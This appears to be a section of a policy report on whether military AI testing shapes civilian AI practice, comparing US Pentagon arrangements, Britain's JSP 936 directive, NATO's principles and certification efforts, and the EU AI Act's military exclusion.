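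Other developers separate their government and public products to different degrees. Google offers government customers "air-gapped" cloud systems, which are physically cut off from the internet. xAI's government package included Grok 4, the same model it was selling to the public (Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions*). In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud, and in February 2026 it announced a custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil. OpenAI keeps control of its own safety software under its Pentagon contract.

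Developers' military and civilian products are partly separate. Developers separate the parts that are inexpensive to separate, such as the servers, the terms of use and the last stage of training, which shapes how a model responds. They have good reason to share the initial training on enormous amounts of data, because it is expensive. Scale AI has done this openly with Defense Llama, a military model it made by further training Meta's public Llama 3.

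Under this arrangement, improvements move more easily from civilian products to military ones than the other way. When a developer improves the shared model for its civilian customers, the next government version can include the improvement. The developer makes changes for the military last, and they stay in the military version. If Pentagon testers found that Claude Gov misread a dialect, for example, Anthropic could correct the government model without changing the public one.

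If a Pentagon test finds a fault in the model underlying both the military and civilian versions, the same fault could affect hospitals and banks. The developer would have a reason to repair both versions, and might add the test to its usual set so that the fault didn't return. This is probably the best way for military testing to influence a frontier model, but it depends on the Pentagon telling the developer what it found, which may be hard if the test is classified.

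The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration shows that a security agency's knowledge can be used in Anthropic's public product. But they intended the classifier to protect ordinary customer traffic from the start, whereas Anthropic would have to take any lesson from Claude Gov off a classified network before using it in the public product.

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks and the first to offer custom models for national security (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Anthropic has therefore had the longest time to learn from such customers, which makes it a sensible place to look for signs that defense testing has changed a frontier developer's habits.

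### Open tools that defense money supports

The use of software is easier to trace than the adoption of habits. If a bank's engineers use a testing library that the Pentagon paid for, the library's name appears in the bank's code, so there is no need to rely on a press release.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a free library for attacking and defending AI models. An engineer can use it to change an image slightly until a classifier mislabels it, to corrupt training data, or to try to copy a model by sending it queries. IBM released it in 2018. DARPA later supported its development through a program on defending AI against deception, and IBM passed the project to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open software. Civilian security teams can also use the library. Microsoft, for example, drew on its attacks for Counterfit, a tool released in 2021 for testing the security of AI systems.

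The toolbox is a better example of defense influence than anything in the three companies' documents. DARPA's program affected how far the toolbox developed, but IBM had written and published it before the program began. DARPA also paid for research and didn't require anyone to test a product. This resembles the effect that Moretti and colleagues measured, in which public research money leads companies to do more research of their own, more than the spread of a purchasing standard.

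The Pentagon's CDAO develops the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) to give military programs common software for testing AI models, and has released much of it openly. CDAO's 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, list JATIC alongside guides and other tools for testers. The slides divide testing into four kinds. Testers examine the model alone, then the model inside a larger system, then how well it helps people observe and decide, and finally how it performs on realistic missions against realistic opponents.

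A civilian company could reuse software for the first kind of testing almost unchanged. A library that measures how a vehicle classifier copes with blur works equally well on footage from a drone or a warehouse camera. The fourth kind needs soldiers, terrain and someone to play the enemy, which open tools cannot provide. These tools are therefore likely to spread the part of military testing that civilian engineers already do best.

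Download counts would be weak evidence that JATIC had spread, because they include downloads by students, defense contractors and automated systems that fetch the same file every night. Published code from a civilian company would be much stronger evidence if it depended on a JATIC library, especially if the company had no military customers.

### Where frontier safety frameworks come from

Frontier developers published their first safety frameworks before the Pentagon had a testing method they could have borrowed. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI appeared in December 2024 and did not cover generative AI. MIL-STD-882 and Directive 3000.09 already existed, but neither explains how to test a general-purpose model.

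Anthropic cites civilian sources for its safety practices in several places. It named the AI Safety Levels in its first framework after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. In *Voluntary commitments*, the company distinguishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, from a framework it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. It connects this work to a G7 code of conduct and to commitments that developers made at a summit in Seoul.

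Google DeepMind's framework refers to security levels from a RAND report on protecting trained models from theft. The report ranks protections by the attackers they could stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. This connects the framework to the defense world, because RAND began as an Air Force project and still does a great deal of military research. But the levels concern security rather than whether a model works, and RAND's advice is not a Pentagon standard.

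Anthropic also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which follows the pattern of ISO 9001 and so derives distantly from the Pentagon's 1959 quality rules. The inherited pattern includes no tests of models, and a developer can adopt the standard today without knowing its origin.

The Federation of American Scientists writes that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. A developer would therefore have trouble finding a suitable current military standard to cite or apply to its civilian products.

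Heidy Khlaaf's 2025 assessment of four leading commercial models also suggests that developers weren't building to military standards. After looking at published evaluation results, Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the models would probably fall short of the thresholds normally expected of critical defense systems. This is an expert's judgment, not a trial result, and it depends on the task. A model that is too unreliable to identify targets may be good enough to draft a supply request.

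### What the companies' engineers might know

Borrowing from defense may not appear in a company's announcements or policies, even if the people who did the work would recognise it. When NASA adopted system safety in the 1960s, engineers and contractors brought the methods from missile programs. Kratsios similarly moved from the Pentagon to Scale AI, and less prominent engineers may have brought a checklist or a way of recording failures with them, unannounced.

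Interviewers could find such cases if they asked the right people. Bowne's survey and interviews, the closest existing work, covered business leaders' views of the Pentagon as a customer. Executives know why their company accepted a contract but may not know why its civilian team tests software the way it does. An engineer who has worked on both the defense and civilian versions of a product could name a test, the month it entered the civilian version and the reason for adding it. The interviewer could then check the date against the company's version history.

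## How Britain, NATO and the European Union link military and civilian AI rules

In the United States, AI testing methods have passed mostly from commercial developers to the military. This could be due to American purchasing law, the Pentagon's hurry, or something more general about buying AI. Britain, NATO and the European Union are a useful comparison because they separate military and civilian AI differently.

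### Britain's directive on dependable AI

Britain's nearest equivalent to the Pentagon's AI testing manual is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It covers AI throughout the ministry, from software that identifies objects in surveillance footage to language models for human resources. It includes generative AI, which the Pentagon's manual does not, and excludes only everyday tools such as search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of office assistants.

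A project team must define the conditions in which the AI should work, called its operational design domain. For the vehicle classifier, these might be daylight and light fog, at heights of 100 to 400 metres. The team must test the AI throughout those conditions and at their limits, and show that it behaves safely outside them. It must also keep separate data for training, the developers' own tests and verification by another team. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new.

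The level of approval a project needs depends on the ethical risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A project with minor or moderate risk can get approval within its own part of the ministry, but one with major risk needs defence-wide oversight. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer.

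Like Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 has no general pass mark. But it suggests that when AI replaces people or older software, the risk of failure should be no greater than before. If human analysts mislabel 3 vehicles in every 100, a classifier that replaces them should mislabel no more than 3. The weakness of this approach is that the test is easier to pass when the analysts are careless.

### What suppliers have to prove

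JSP 936 binds ministry staff, so, like the American rules, it reaches companies only through contracts. It is more definite than the American rules about what staff must demand. Suppliers must show that they have the people, processes and experience to deliver a trustworthy product. If they build on someone else's software, they must explain convincingly why this hasn't made the product less trustworthy. JSP 936 also requires documentation of the origin of all training and test data, including data from third parties. Contracts "should" consider access to the data, algorithms and models, which is a weaker requirement.

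A small classifier company could probably meet the rule on data, but a frontier developer that trained its model on much of the public internet would find it far harder and might refuse to disclose what it does know. JSP 936 lets project teams depart from a requirement they can't meet if they assess and manage the extra risk, so a team could record the unmet data rule as a risk and still use the model. The team may also have to add its own checks where a supplier's evidence falls short.

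The ministry's cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A 2025 progress report, described in the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, stated that every major organisation in the ministry had appointed its senior officer. This is evidence that part of the directive has been put into practice, but it concerns staffing, not test results. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a report on the difficulties of applying JSP 936. According to the news aggregator Pulse Augur, they based it on a structured review of the directive's requirements. Such a review can find rules that are hard to follow, but it can't show how often projects break them.

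### Civilian standards first

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes how this civilian government unit and the Ministry of Defence together developed the British principles behind JSP 936.

JSP 936 also tells programmes to adopt civil standards where possible and to consult military ones for the "military delta", the needs that civilian users don't have. A team that buys a civilian robot or drone containing AI must work out how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, then test how far its performance drops. The directive emphasises enemies who try to make the system fail.

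British policy therefore makes borrowing from civilian practice the default. If a British military test resembles a civilian one, the ministry most likely followed that policy. JSP 936 contains no instruction for suppliers to use military tests on their civilian products.

### NATO's principles and its missing certificate

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to be tested within them throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification. The Pentagon's reliability principle, adopted in 2020, uses almost the same phrase.

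The similar wording suggests that military rules on AI spread more readily between armed forces than to civilian companies. Allenhöfer expects the same of purchasing criteria. An essay in The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, describes a more direct route, arguing that Australian commanders who use an ally's targeting software in practice work to whatever standard the ally built into it. The essay presents this as a professional judgment and gives no measured cases.

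NATO has tried to turn its principles into something companies could use. In February 2023, its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to help industry and institutions check their AI projects. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. Britain's defence ministry still described the standard as under development in November 2024. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion. NATO may have finished the standard without publishing it, but civilian companies could hardly adopt it in that case. Even a published standard would bind only NATO's own bodies, because the board's founding document lets member countries decide whether to use NATO's toolkits.

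NATO usually approves systems through accreditation, which is also hard to transfer to civilian markets. MRU (2026), a report from Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania, contrasts accreditation with civilian law's conformity assessment. In accreditation, an authority decides whether a particular system may operate in a particular setting, while in a conformity assessment, a company shows that its product meets set requirements before selling it. The company can then show the conformity mark to every customer, whereas a power company would learn little from a system's permission to run on one NATO network.

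NATO's test centres are a more promising route for military testing to influence civilian products. Its innovation accelerator, DIANA, helps start-ups develop dual-use technology and had 182 affiliated test centres by March 2024. In its revised AI strategy, NATO planned to use these centres to test AI across the alliance. A separate NATO range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. If a start-up found a fault in its drone at one of these sites, it could easily correct the civilian model too. Testing there would also help with the shortage of independent laboratories. However, NATO's published account gives no example of a civilian product that changed as a result.

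### ISO/IEC 42001 as a military shortcut

NATO often adopts civilian standards instead of writing its own. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* explains that the alliance can accept a civil standard and supplement it where it doesn't fully suit military needs. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is an obvious candidate for adoption. According to NSAI, Ireland's standards body, it applies to organisations of any size that develop, deploy or rely heavily on AI.

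There is little public evidence that NATO relies on the civilian standard yet. Neither NATO's revised AI strategy nor its page on innovation mentions it. If NATO did adopt it, a civilian standard would be shaping military practice, the reverse of what happened when the Pentagon's quality rules became a model for ISO 9000.

A certificate would save some effort, because a supplier could use it to help show a British project team that it has competent staff and orderly procedures, including for recording where data came from. But, like an ISO 9000 certificate, it wouldn't show how well the product works, such as how often the classifier fails in fog or what happens when an enemy paints over a truck's markings.

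### The AI Act's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act is a civilian law that excludes AI systems that companies sell or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. EU countries kept defence out largely because the EU treaties leave national security to each country.

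The word "exclusively" matters most for dual-use companies. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls within the law, and its supplier must comply. For example, a company might sell the same drone vision software to an army, which looks for vehicles, and to a power company, which looks for damaged lines.

| How the company sells the software | Does the Act apply? |
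|---|---|
| One product for both customers | Yes, to the product, but not to the army's military use of it |
| A separate version for the army alone | Not to the army's version |
| The army's version, which a civilian fire service later borrows | Yes, for the fire service, which has to make sure that the software complies |

How much the Act demands depends on what the power company does with the software. If the software only sorts photographs for a repair crew, it is probably not "high-risk", and few duties apply. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity. If the software spots an overheating line and cuts the power to prevent a fire, it very likely counts as one. (Aviation rules would cover any AI that flies the drone.)

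For a high-risk system, the company must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable and representative data, keep technical records, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. It must also make the system appropriately accurate and robust, tell customers how accurate it is, and watch for problems after the sale.

### How the army could benefit

Suppose the company tests the power company's version in bad weather for the first time because the Act requires it to consider foreseeable conditions. The software finds 95% of faults on clear days but only 70% in fog. The company collects more foggy images and retrains the part of the model that both products share, and the software then finds 88% of faults in fog. The army's version also improves, from finding 62% of vehicles in fog to 75%, although the army didn't ask for the change.

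The army's score for vehicles under camouflage nets stays at 40%, because no power company needs to test for them. In this case the civilian law has raised the starting point for the military tests, but the army still has to test for conditions that only military systems face.

As with American military tests, the company could avoid this by selling two versions, especially if the army already needs its own for a classified network. The Act is therefore most likely to help armies that buy products close to the civilian version. An army whose version shares a model with the civilian one would still get some of the benefit, as it did with the foggy images.

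The army would also get less independent checking than it might expect, because the Act lets the company carry out the conformity assessment itself for this kind of high-risk use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. A full technical file would exist, but the Act gives the army no special right to it, so the army would have to ask for it in its contract.

The high-risk rules are not binding yet. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay because the supporting standards weren't ready. In 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to apply them from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on sale before those dates are generally exempt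 unless their design changes significantly. A company may prepare early, but for now the effect on military products is a prediction based on the wording of the law.

### Speed and responsibility in three countries

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined how Ukraine, the United States and Britain are trying to buy military AI faster. They drew on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop. They chose the countries as illustrations and don't present them as typical.

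| Country | How it buys faster | Checks on responsibility | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Units buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products | Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review | How reviewers carry it out |
| United States | The Replicator program aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months | Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles | How officials apply them on such a short schedule |
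| Britain | Limits of five years for equipment and three for digital programmes, with early versions that improve in use | JSP 936 and its senior officers | How the purchasing model takes AI policy into account |

All three countries work more closely with suppliers, buy in shorter cycles and try new ways of getting assurance. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that none of this is inherently irresponsible. Officials in frequent contact with suppliers can ask whether they need AI at all, and each new version gives them another chance to stop, provided a named person has the authority to do so. They warn that officials may accept a supplier's assurances without checking them, and they want governments to maintain their own testing staff or use trusted outside laboratories.

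The argument is reasonable, but it rests on policies and expert opinion. Goussac and Boulanin did not compare the failure rates of systems bought quickly and slowly, so the study can't show that quick purchases are as safe as slow ones. The study also leaves out support functions such as logistics and human resources, where armed forces use many ordinary chatbots.

The comparison makes a purely American explanation less likely. Britain has no equivalent of the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, yet like the Pentagon it looks to civilian standards first and relies on contracts to bind suppliers. In the EU, civilian law may improve some military products. Public documents from Britain, NATO and the Pentagon contain no clear case of a company adopting a military AI test for its civilian customers.

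Britain may soon offer better evidence of whether defense testing shapes commercial AI practice. In November 2025, its Defence AI Centre and the British company Advai launched a pilot of the AI Model Arena, which measures models against the Ministry of Defence's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Goussac and Boulanin urge governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test methods. If Britain published its benchmarks with pass marks, civilian developers could copy them, and researchers could check whether the same tests were later used on products that no military had bought.
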